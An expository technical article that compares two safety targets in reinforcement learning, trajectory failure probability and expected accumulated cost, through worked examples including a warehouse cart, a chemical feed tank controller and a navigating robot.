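# Failure Probability over a Whole Trajectory versus Expected Accumulated Cost as the Target for AI Safety

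## The two definitions of a safe agent, and when they rank agents differently

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to do its task well without causing more damage than its designers can accept. The agent may act hundreds or thousands of times before its task ends, so the designers have to define what counts as too much damage over the whole sequence.

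Designers commonly define a safe agent by capping either the probability that anything goes wrong during a run or the average total harm that builds up over the run's steps. In many problems, both caps allow nearly the same agents, so the choice between them matters little. In others, the two measures rank agents in opposite orders. Much of the difference comes from how each measure treats a run that goes wrong more than once.

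### Policies, trajectories and costs

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. For a cart that moves pallets in a warehouse, the state might be the cart's position and speed, the actions might be steering and braking, and the reward might be the number of pallets it delivers.

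A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory (also called an episode or a run), which is the full sequence of states and actions over T time steps, where T is the horizon. A warehouse is partly unpredictable because people walk about and floors get wet, so the same policy produces a different trajectory every day. Any claim about a policy's safety is therefore a claim about a distribution of trajectories.

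The designer declares some states safe and the rest unsafe. A violation is a time step at which the system is in an unsafe state. The designer can also attach a safety cost to each step, separate from the reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives two typical examples, a cost that marks entry into an unsafe state and a cost that measures damage. The simplest choice is a cost of 1 for every violation and 0 for every other step. The total cost of a run is then its number of violations, N, which lies between 0 and T.

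### The two targets in symbols

The two ways of capping harm look like this:

Failure probability: P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ

Expected cost: E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

P stands for probability and E for the average over trajectories. The failure limit δ is the largest acceptable probability that a trajectory contains a violation. The safety cost at step t is cₜ, and the cost budget d is the largest acceptable average of the sum of these costs. When each cost is either 0 or 1, the budget constraint is E[N] ≤ d.

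Operations researchers call the limit on failure probability a joint chance constraint, because it sets a minimum probability that all T steps are safe. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe when its whole trajectory stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. They point out that this is stricter than an earlier definition, which applied that minimum to each step separately. An agent with a 99% chance of being safe at any single step can still fail in most or even all of its runs.

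The limit on expected cost belongs to the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the standard CMDP definition, states that this constraint does not guarantee a cost of at most d on every trajectory. A δ in a paper on safe learning is also not necessarily a limit on the probability of failure. One theorem in the same paper holds "with probability at least 1 − 2δ", but this is the probability, over the randomness in the learning process, that every policy the algorithm selects for execution has an expected cost within the budget.

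In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object that a cost budget allows violations in every trajectory as long as their amount stays below the threshold, even though one collision is too many for a self-driving car.

### Heating oil and queues

The failure limit comes from chance-constrained programming, a branch of operations research that began in the 1950s. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) describes its origin. Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil, and demand depended on the weather. The first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, so its solution guarded against a nature of "clairvoyant malevolence", which seemed unrealistic. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some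 conceivable winters would have exhausted its resources, and it had run short several times before. The planners therefore required the plan to meet all demand almost all of the time, rather than always.

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out the method for planning under uncertainty in general. A planner with several such rules can either give each rule its own probability or set a single probability that all of them hold together. An oil supplier with a 95% chance of meeting demand in each of five winter months, for example, has only a 77% chance of meeting it in all five, if the months are independent. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied the mathematics of the joint version.

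The cost budget comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, whose standard text is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In Altman's typical problem, a controller sends as much traffic as possible through a system while keeping delays and losses low. Limiting the average total makes sense there because one late message does little harm and a hundred do roughly a hundred times as much, but it is less obvious that the harm from collisions adds up the same way.

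### One identity and two bounds

Every run has either no violations or at least one. Runs without violations add nothing to the average of N, so

E[N] = P(N = 0) × 0 + P(N ≥ 1) × E[N given N ≥ 1],

which leaves

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N given N ≥ 1].

The expected number of violations is the probability that a run fails times the average number of violations in a failed run. If all violations cost the same and future costs aren't discounted, the two targets differ only because expected cost also depends on that average.

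A failed run contains at least 1 violation and at most T. Putting these extremes in place of the average gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ T × P(N ≥ 1).

The left-hand inequality is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Here the events are a violation at each step from 1 to T, and their chances sum to E[N]. Safety proofs often use this bound because it holds however the violations depend on one another.

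If each violation costs 1, keeping the expected total cost within a budget of d = δ guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. But a policy can meet that failure limit and still exceed the budget by a factor of up to T. With 1,000 steps, a failure probability of 1% is compatible with as many as 10 expected violations per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) lists the two targets as separate examples of a safety constraint and states that they are not equivalent, even though a suitable choice of cost and budget implies the failure limit.

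### A reversal over 100 steps

Suppose T = 100 and the warehouse cart can follow one of three policies. Policy A never leaves the safe set, so it scores best on both measures, but it also never delivers a pallet. Policy B clips the edge of a forbidden zone exactly once in every episode. Policy C stays in the safe set in 96% of episodes and spends every step of the other 4% in the forbidden zone.

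| Policy | Failure probability | Violations in a failed episode | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.04 | 100 | 4 |

A designer who compares expected costs picks B, which has an expected cost of 1, over C, which has an expected cost of 4. A designer who compares failure probabilities picks C, because it fails with probability 0.04 and B fails with probability 1. A cost budget of d = 2 permits B but rules out C, and a failure limit of δ = 0.05 does the reverse. More data would not resolve the disagreement, since both designers already know all the numbers exactly.

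B is at the lower bound in this example (its expected cost equals its failure probability) and C is at the upper bound (its expected cost is 100 times its failure probability), but the rankings can also reverse in less extreme cases. C has the higher expected cost whenever its failed episodes contain more than 25 violations on average, because 0.04 × 25 = 1, which is B's expected cost. More generally, if one policy fails k times less often than another, it has the higher expected cost when its failed episodes contain, on average, more than k times as many violations. An episode can contain at most T violations, so longer horizons leave more room for reversals, and none can occur at T = 1.

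Which designer is right depends on what the forbidden zone is. If it is a strip of floor where the cart's noise disturbs people in the next room, harm grows with the time spent there, and over 100 episodes B causes 100 units of it while C causes about 400. If it is the drop at the edge of a loading dock, B wrecks the cart in all 100 episodes and C in about 4. The other 99 violations in each of C's bad episodes add no harm, because the cart has already fallen.

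### When the two numbers nearly agree

Many safety problems are very different from policy C. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has the same small, independent chance p of a violation. The expected number of violations is then 1,000 × p, and the failure probability is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Chance of a violation per step | Expected violations | Failure probability | Average violations in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
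| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 1.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99996 | 10 |

In the top row the two numbers differ by half a percent of their value, so a designer could use either. A failed run almost always contains a single violation, so counting violations gives nearly the same result as counting failed runs. For small risks the gap is about half the square of the expected number of violations. By the third row the union bound is useless as an estimate, because it gives an upper limit of 1 for a probability of 0.63. In the bottom row the failure probability is almost 1. A policy with p = 0.02 would have twice as many violations as one with p = 0.01, but both would fail in nearly every run, so a designer who looks only at failure probability couldn't tell that the policy with p = 0.01 is better.

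The two definitions can disagree even when failures are rare. A variant of policy C that spends 100 steps in the forbidden zone in one episode out of 10,000 has an expected cost of 0.01, the same as the top row, but its failure probability is 0.0001, about one-hundredth of the top row's.

### Repetition, clustering, severity and timing

Four features of a problem can pull the targets apart, and real cases often mix them.

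The two definitions differ most plainly in how they treat repeated violations. After the first violation in a run, each further violation adds to the expected cost but doesn't change the failure probability. This is a defect of the failure probability when harm accumulates, as with doses of radiation or minutes above a speed limit. When the first violation is fatal, the expected cost is misleading because it counts later ones, unless the model sends the system into an absorbing failure state, which it never leaves and where it incurs no further cost. An agent that maximises reward under a limit on failure probability could also exploit the fact that later violations don't count towards the limit, if its state includes a violation flag, one bit that records whether a violation has already happened.

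Policies with the same expected cost can have different failure probabilities, depending on how violations cluster across runs. Suppose the chance of a violation is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, so the expected number per run is 1. If 1% of runs are unsafe at every step and the rest have no violations, the failure probability is 0.01. If violations are independent, it is 0.63. If every run has exactly one violation, at a random step, it is 1. All three policies also pass the same step-by-step test of 99% safety, which is why the stricter definition that Paternain and colleagues adopt is useful.

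Violations can also cluster within a single run, and neither target measures this. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, show two trajectories in which an agent tries to approach the centre of a circle without entering a grey zone. The total costs are similar, but the longest unbroken stretch in the zone is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. Both trajectories count as failures, so using failure probability instead of expected cost would not help distinguish them. Eckel and colleagues argue that a long stretch is more harmful than a few brief lapses, and also less informative for a learning agent, which needs experience near the boundary. They propose a separate measure based on the longest stretch of consecutive violations.

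Both definitions can fail to distinguish severe violations from mild ones. Suppose a scratched pallet has a cost of 1 and an injured worker has a cost of 1,000. A policy that scratches one pallet in every run then has the same expected cost, 1, as a policy that injures one worker in every thousand runs. Eckel and colleagues criticize expected cost for treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. If scratches and injuries both count as failures, the failure probability is 1 for the scratching policy and 0.001 for the injuring policy, so the injuring policy ranks as safer. Designers usually fix this by defining the safe set so that only the severe outcome lies outside it. Paternain and colleagues allow several safe sets, each with its own failure limit, so a designer can be strict about injuries and lenient about scratches. Another fix is to limit the conditional value at risk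 (CVaR), the average cost of a specified worst fraction of episodes. When costs are unequal, the union bound guarantees that expected cost is an upper limit on failure probability only if every violation costs at least 1.

Discounting makes the accumulated cost depend on when a failure happens. Most reinforcement learning algorithms multiply the reward or cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later events count for less. A common value is 0.99, which Eckel and colleagues used for all five algorithms they compared. Since 0.99 to the power 500 is about 0.0066, a catastrophe at step 500 adds less than 1% of its cost to the total. If the designer gives the catastrophe a cost of 1,000, it adds about 6.6, less than a scrape with a cost of 7 in the first few steps. An undiscounted failure probability gives the same weight to a failure at any step up to the horizon.

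A discount factor can reasonably be read as the chance that a run continues after each step. Paternain and colleagues point out that, up to a constant, a discounted sum equals an ordinary sum over a run of random length. With a factor of 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step and a 0.0066 chance of still being under way at step 500. If runs really end like that, the discounting is correct. If the cart works a full shift of several thousand steps every day, the discounting misrepresents how long runs last and gives too little weight to late disasters.

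Discounting also weakens the link between the two targets. Mestres and colleagues calculate that under a discounted budget, the failure probability can exceed the intended limit by a factor equal to the average of γ⁻ᵏ as k runs from 0 to the horizon. For γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, this factor is about 30, so a designer who aims for a failure probability of 1% gets a guarantee of only about 30%. A policy whose violations all happen at the last step can reach that figure. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained with a discount factor below 1 because it worked better in their experiments, and they give the tighter budget that restores the guarantee.

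### Why expected cost became the default

Expected cost has a computational advantage. Costs add up over steps just as rewards do, so the methods that estimate and improve expected reward also work for expected cost. The usual approach is to train the agent to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the weight on cost. Kushwaha and colleagues give a rule for adjusting λ during training, which adds a small multiple of the measured cost minus the limit d. λ therefore rises when the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is below it. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, worked out the underlying theory for expected total costs. Fixing λ in advance is less reliable. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed λ is not, in general, guaranteed to reach the solution of the constrained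 problem, and Paternain and colleagues warn that a very heavy weight on safety can produce a policy that is safe because it does not achieve its goal.

There are other options besides these two targets. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collected seven common forms of safety constraint and worked out how they relate.

| Constraint | What must hold |
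|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | The average discounted total cost is within a limit |
| State constraint | The average discounted number of visits to unsafe states is within a limit |
| Joint chance constraint | The probability of any visit to an unsafe state is within a limit |
| Expected instantaneous cost | The average cost at each step is within that step's limit |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | The discounted total cost is within a limit with probability 1 |
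| Almost-sure instantaneous cost, fixed limit | The cost at every step is within one common limit with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure instantaneous cost, varying limit | The cost at every step is within that step's limit with probability 1 |

The state constraint is an expected cumulative cost constraint in which every cost is 0 or 1. Without discounting, it is also what Wachi and colleagues call a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint. By Boole's inequality, any policy that meets the state constraint also meets the chance constraint with the same limit, but some policies meet only the chance constraint. The almost-sure constraints are stricter than either target because they allow no bad runs. Wachi and colleagues observe that they usually bring more safety and less reward.

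Wachi and colleagues also show how to rewrite a limit on the expected total cost as limits on the expected cost at each step. Each step's limit is the average amount left of the total allowed, so it depends on how much cost the policy incurs at earlier steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) stresses that when the designer fixes each step's limit beforehand, low costs at one step cannot offset a high cost at another, as they can under a limit on the total.

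The survey also lists more than twenty algorithms for expected cumulative cost but only four pieces of work on the joint chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues call the chance constraint "quite challenging" to solve directly, and report that most earlier work relies on approximations or special assumptions. Chen and colleagues also suspect that this difficulty explains the imbalance, because a failure probability is not a sum over steps, so the standard formulas for improving a policy do not apply to it without changes. An engineer who starts with a failure limit may therefore end up training the agent on a cost budget.

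## A chemical feed tank: when failure ends the run, the two targets are the same

If a run ends at its first violation, training on a cost budget enforces the failure limit exactly. Geibel and Wysotzki proved this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005) and used it to train a controller for a tank in a chemical plant.

### The plant

The tank feeds a distillation column, which separates a mixture into two substances. Two streams fill the tank at randomly varying rates, and the controller sets how fast liquid flows to the column. Li, Wendt and colleagues posed the problem in 2002 and solved a simplified version by mathematical programming.

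The column works best with a steady feed of 0.8 (in scaled units), so the controller should keep the outflow close to that rate. At each of 16 steps it picks one of 21 rates between 0.55 and 1.05, and its reward is the negative squared distance between that rate and 0.8. It should also keep the tank level between 0.25 and 0.75. In the full problem, the concentration of one substance must also stay between 0.1 and 0.4, and that of the other between 0.6 and 0.9.

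These aims conflict because the inflow surges at the start. It averages 1.8 in the first two steps and 1.5 in the next two, and later falls to 0.2. Each unit of inflow above the outflow raises the level by 0.1. If the controller holds the outflow at 0.8, the average level climbs from 0.4 to 0.74 in four steps, just below the upper limit. The standard deviation of the level at that point is about 0.02, so the level has roughly a 30% chance of exceeding that limit. To lower that chance, the controller has to send the column more than the desired flow during the surge.

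Geibel and Wysotzki call a state an error state if the level or a concentration is outside its limits. They define the risk of a policy as the probability that a run reaches an error state, and they look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with a risk of at most ω. Their risk is the failure probability, and their ω is the failure limit δ. They limit the risk rather than minimise it because an operator who accepts some risk can get a steadier feed.

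### Why the expected cost equals the failure probability

In Geibel and Wysotzki's model, error states are terminal, so a run ends when it reaches one. Runs can also end harmlessly. Either way, the system then moves to an extra state, η, where it stays and nothing more happens. For a run that fails, η is an absorbing failure state.

The safety cost is 1 when the system moves from an error state to η, and 0 at every other step. Let C be the total cost of a run. A run that reaches an error state leaves it once, for η, and can never return, so C = 1. A run that never reaches an error state has C = 0. The average of C is therefore

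E[C] = 1 × P(C = 1) + 0 × P(C = 0) = P(the run reaches an error state).

This is Geibel and Wysotzki's Proposition 4.1. The expected total cost equals the failure probability, so a cost budget of d = δ allows exactly the same policies as a failure limit of δ. The union bound, which is usually loose, becomes an equality because every failed run contains exactly one violation. This holds for any noise and any policy.

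A run incurs the cost when it leaves an error state rather than when it enters one. A run that starts in an error state has a risk of 1, but a cost incurred only on entry would miss it.

Later methods for safe learning use the same reduction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) trains an agent while a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that is too risky. It represents the unsafe region by two states: the agent passes through the first once, at a cost of 1, and then stays in the second forever at no cost. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) ends the episode at failure, so the expected sum of the 0-or-1 costs is the probability of failure. The method trains a deliberately pessimistic estimate of this probability and uses it to reject risky actions. In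 simulated robot tasks, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods.

The proof needs a discount factor γ of exactly 1, because a smaller γ counts a later failure as less than 1 and so makes the average lower than the failure probability. Wagener and colleagues show that their discounted sum is a weighted average of the failure probabilities over all possible horizons, with the most weight on short ones. If a designer limits this sum, the failure probability over one fixed horizon can still exceed the limit, but Mestres and colleagues show that the possible excess shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

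### Violations that do not end the run

A real tank can keep running after its level reaches 0.76, but Geibel and Wysotzki end the run there, reasoning that further violations make no difference to a joint chance constraint. A designer who wants the run to continue can keep the two targets equal by using a violation flag.

The flag is 0 at the start, changes to 1 at the first violation, and never changes back. The cost at each step is the increase in the flag. Here is how this works for a tank whose level crosses the upper limit of 0.75 twice:

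| Step | Level | Ordinary cost | Flag | Cost with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The increases add up to the flag's final value, which is 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected total is therefore still the failure probability, even though the run continues after a violation. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, use an equivalent construction for runs that never end. Their flag starts at 1 and drops to 0, and a second bit marks the step when it drops.

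But the best policy now depends on the past. Suppose the level is 0.74 at step 5 in two runs, and the tank has already overflowed in one of them. In the run without an overflow, the controller should open the outlet further to avoid one. In the other run, the failure limit no longer gives it a reason to, so it earns the most reward by returning the level to 0.8. A controller whose only inputs are the time and the level cannot treat the two runs differently.

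Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, prove that an optimal policy for a finite horizon needs only one bit of history. The policy may also have to be random. If one deterministic policy fails in 4% of runs and another in 14%, choosing the second with 60% probability before each run meets a 10% limit exactly. Schmid and colleagues also warn that optimal policies can favour actions that are likely to break the limits when every safe action has a high cost.

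If the horizon is unlimited and every step carries at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of an overflow, whatever the controller does, the tank will eventually overflow with probability 1, so no policy can meet a failure limit below 1. Cordiano and colleagues show that a limit over infinite time is achievable only if the probability that the first violation happens at step t shrinks fast enough as t grows, as it can, for example, when the disturbances die away.

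### Penalties and variance

Geibel and Wysotzki object to the simpler approach of subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the system fails, because the designer then doesn't know how large the resulting risk is. An operator who wants a failure probability of at most 10% cannot tell whether a penalty of 5 or 50 will achieve it. They also think the return, which in a chemical plant stands for the yield, should not include the cost of an explosion that could kill people.

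Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets the rate at which training trades the requirement against performance, but not how closely the trained model meets the requirement. In one of their examples, finding the coefficient that left half of a network's parameters at zero took seven training runs. They also note that a developer can quietly relax a requirement by lowering its coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. Raising a written failure limit from 1% to 2% is much easier to notice.

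In some problems no penalty coefficient works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = 30 degrees, where cos x is 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x for a fixed c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0 degrees, which is stricter than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1, 0 and 90 degrees tie for the minimum, and 30 degrees gives a higher value than either.

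Randomising removes this obstacle if the limit applies to an average. Choosing 0 degrees half the time and 90 degrees the other half keeps the average of sin x at 0.5 and lowers the average of cos x from 0.87 to 0.5. For the same reason, Schmid and colleagues can find an optimal policy by searching over Lagrange multipliers if the controller may choose between two policies at random. Without randomising, the search can miss the best policy.

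There is also a good argument for penalties. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study deterministic systems that start in a state from which the controller can avoid failure forever. They prove that some finite penalty makes the optimal controller both safe and as good as any safe controller can be, and that a larger penalty does no harm. An engineer often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, but can simply choose a very large one. (In practice, an extreme penalty can make learning harder.)

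The tank's inflows are random, so no controller can rule out an overflow. A huge penalty would push the controller towards the lowest risk it can reach, even if the operator would accept a 10% risk to get a steadier feed. Penalties therefore suit systems that are required to have zero failures and can meet that requirement. If the operator has decided to accept a small risk, an explicit limit is more suitable.

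Geibel and Wysotzki also reject variance, a common measure of risk in finance. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets the best possible reward, 0, in every run, so its reward has no variance. But by the calculation above, the tank overflows in roughly 30% of runs or more. Geibel and Wysotzki tested this point by training controllers with an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch that can be set anywhere from risk-seeking to risk-averse. The setting made little difference to what the controllers learned, because the constant outflow has both the best average and the best worst case.

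Adding a cost for failure to the reward would not make variance a reliable measure of safety. If a failure costs M and nothing else varies, the variance is M² × ρ × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the failure probability. The variance is highest at ρ = 0.5 and falls to zero at ρ = 1, so a policy that always fails has the same variance as one that never fails.

### Raising the weight on reward until the risk reaches the limit

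Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises

ξ × expected reward − risk,

where ξ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts. For each state and action, the agent keeps one estimate of the reward still to come and another of the probability of ending in an error state. It updates both by a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that moves an old estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just observed plus its estimate for the next state.

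Training starts at ξ = 0, where reward doesn't matter and the agent learns a policy with the lowest risk it can find. If that risk exceeds ω, the limit probably can't be met. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ slightly, continues training from the existing estimates, and checks the risk again. When the risk exceeds ω, it stops and keeps a policy from before that point.

Dividing the objective by ξ turns it into expected reward minus 1/ξ times the risk. For any fixed ξ, the agent therefore trains with a failure penalty of 1/ξ, as Geibel and Wysotzki note for the case where reward and risk have the same discount factor. In the usual notation, 1/ξ is the Lagrange multiplier λ. Their method thus searches through penalties, but it measures the failure probability at every stage and stops at a limit the operator has stated.

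Geibel and Wysotzki call the method a heuristic. It considers only deterministic policies that do not change over time, so it can miss better ones, and learning may oscillate if the reward is discounted and the risk is not. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives a small example in which a simple learner with a failure probability limit of 0.85 never settles on a policy. The agent starts with a failure state immediately to its left and the goal two steps to its right. From the starting square, a move goes in the chosen direction 70% of the time. On the square between the start and the goal, the agent has no choice of action. It reaches the goal 30% of the time and otherwise returns to the start. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, so the agent scores best by going left, which tends to end the run sooner.

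An agent whose current policy is to always go right calculates that going left once and then always right would fail with a probability of 0.82. This is within the limit, so it switches to going left. But always going left fails with a probability of 0.89, which exceeds the limit, so the agent switches back and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues break the cycle by continuing to exclude any action that exceeded the limit in an earlier check.

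### The grid and the tank

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid. The 11 squares along two edges are error states. One goal is beside them and the other is in the far corner. A move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21, reaching a goal earns 1, and the discount factor for reward is 0.9. They set the risk limit ω to 0.13 and applied it to every square outside the error states.

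The policy with the lowest risk met the limit from all 25 of these squares and had an average value of 0.442. It sometimes headed for the distant goal when the near one would have given a reward sooner. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, equivalent to a penalty of about 1.6, with a policy between these two that met the limit everywhere. The oscillation that had been a concern caused no trouble here, and learning with a discounted risk produced the same policy.

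Geibel and Wysotzki compared two controllers with Li and colleagues' solution on the simplified problem, which limits only the tank's level. One controller could see the current level, while the other followed a fixed schedule of outflows, as Li and colleagues' solution does. They trained each controller ten times and tested every result in 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

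| Controller | ω = 0.2 | ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, sees the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that sees the level did best by a wide margin, but it had information the others lacked. The learned fixed schedule was about 15% better than the other fixed schedule at the looser limit and almost 30% worse at the stricter one. Learning is useful here mainly because it works without a model of the plant, and with nonlinear dynamics and non-Gaussian noise.

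To train the fixed schedule, Geibel and Wysotzki also had to give the agent a list of all its past actions, because the time alone does not show whether several steps of low outflow have made an overflow more likely. By the last step this list had 15 entries, which made learning harder.

In the full problem, which adds the limits on concentrations, the lowest risk the algorithm found was 6.2%. An operator who wanted a 5% limit would have learned at ξ = 0 that this controller could not meet it. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that more information about the inflows would lower this risk. They acknowledge that their method can estimate the risk after training but cannot guarantee a limit beforehand.

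### When the run really ends at the catastrophe

Ending the run at the first violation is a simplification for a tank that is slightly too full, but it is accurate for a plant that explodes. The plant can explode only once per run, so the expected number of explosions equals the probability of one. If an explosion costs 1,000 and nothing else has a safety cost, an undiscounted budget of 10 allows the same policies as a failure limit of 1%. The two limits are no longer equivalent if minor spills count toward the same budget, because a policy could then offset a higher chance of an explosion by causing fewer spills.

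The simulator also has to stop when the plant would. If it kept running after an explosion and recorded a violation at that step and every later one, an explosion at step 4 of 16 would have an accumulated cost of 13, and one at step 16 would have a cost of 1. An agent trained on expected cost would then learn to prefer late explosions, even though either explosion destroys the plant.

When all violations cost the same, the two targets can differ only if the run continues after a violation, as when the level rises to 0.76 and falls back at the next step.

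## A navigating robot: a cost budget strict enough to bound failure probability

A simulated robot that drives into an obstacle can drive out and continue, so a single run may contain many violations. Chen and colleagues compared a failure limit with a cost budget in problems of this kind. They calculated how strict a budget must be to guarantee a given failure limit, bounded the reward lost to this strictness, and trained agents under both constraints.

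The main problem is set in a 10 × 10 square with five obstacles. The robot starts outside the obstacles and has 20 moves to reach a goal near one corner. Each action is a velocity, and the reward at each step is the negative squared distance to the goal, so cutting through an obstacle can increase the total reward. Each step the robot spends inside an obstacle counts as a violation.

### Converting a failure limit into a budget

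Let N be the number of violations in a run with T checked steps. The share of safe steps in that run is 1 − N/T. To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ, the designer requires the average share to be at least 1 − δ/T:

E[1 − N/T] ≥ 1 − δ/T

Subtracting both sides from 1 and multiplying by T gives

E[N] ≤ δ,

which guarantees the failure limit by the union bound.

Chen and colleagues write the threshold as 1 − δ/(T + 1) because they number the steps from 0 to T and so check T + 1 of them. The conversion comes from Paternain and colleagues.

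For δ = 0.05 and T = 20, the robot must be safe at 99.75% of its steps on average. A threshold of 95% would not enforce the 5% failure limit, because it allows an average of one violation per run, so every run could fail. Over 1,000 steps the strict threshold rises to 99.995%.

A budget this strict is useful only if some policy can meet it. Paternain and colleagues show that such a policy exists if some policy has a failure probability of at most δ/T, which is 0.25% for the robot. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a policy that fails in 5% of runs, with exactly one violation in each failed run, also meets the budget.

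A robot can meet the failure limit and still exceed the cost budget. If it enters an obstacle in only 1% of runs but stays inside for 10 steps each time, it meets a 5% failure limit, but its expected number of violations is 0.1, twice the budget of 0.05. To meet the budget without shortening its stays, it would have to cut its failure probability to 0.5%, a tenth of what the designer allowed.

But any policy that meets the failure limit also meets the looser budget E[N] ≤ δT, so the failure limit lies between two budgets that differ by a factor of T. Chen and colleagues use this to work out how much the strict budget can reduce reward.

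### What the strict budget costs in reward

Write R_limit for the best expected reward under the failure limit and R_budget for the best expected reward under the strict budget. In the notation used here, Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 is

R_budget ≤ R_limit ≤ R_budget + λδ(T − 1)/T.

For long runs, the last term is close to λδ, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the strict budget. This multiplier measures how fast the best reward rises as the designer lowers the required share of safe steps, so it is large when safety requires giving up a lot of reward.

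The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the strict budget also meets the failure limit. The right-hand inequality comes from the looser budget, which lowers the required share of safe steps from 1 − δ/T to 1 − δ, a change of δ(T − 1)/T. If the agent can use any policy, including random mixtures, the rate at which reward rises never increases as the budget loosens. The total gain is therefore at most λ, the rate at the strict budget, multiplied by the whole change. The best policy under the failure limit also meets the loose budget, so its gain over the best policy under the strict budget has the same upper limit.

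A small example shows how good the bound is. Suppose the robot can choose at random between a safe route and a shortcut worth 10 extra points. In 20% of shortcut runs, it gets stuck in an obstacle for a fixed number of its 20 steps. Under a 5% failure limit, it can take the shortcut in a quarter of its runs, which earns 2.5 extra points on average. Under the strict budget, how often it can take the shortcut depends on how long it gets stuck.

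| Steps stuck | Extra reward, strict budget | Extra reward, failure limit | λ | Upper bound from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 100 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 50 | 2.5 |

The bound is exact when a failed run is unsafe at every step. When a failure lasts one step, the strict budget causes no loss, but the theorem's bound on the loss is still 47.5 points, more than the 10 points the shortcut is worth.

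The two constraints converge as δ goes to 0, because at δ = 0 both forbid every violation. In the example λ stays constant, so the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to δ. In general λ can rise as δ falls, as Chen and colleagues warn, because removing the last few violations may reduce reward the most. For a fixed horizon, λδ still goes to 0 if a perfectly safe policy exists and the best reward does not drop abruptly when the designer forbids the last violations.

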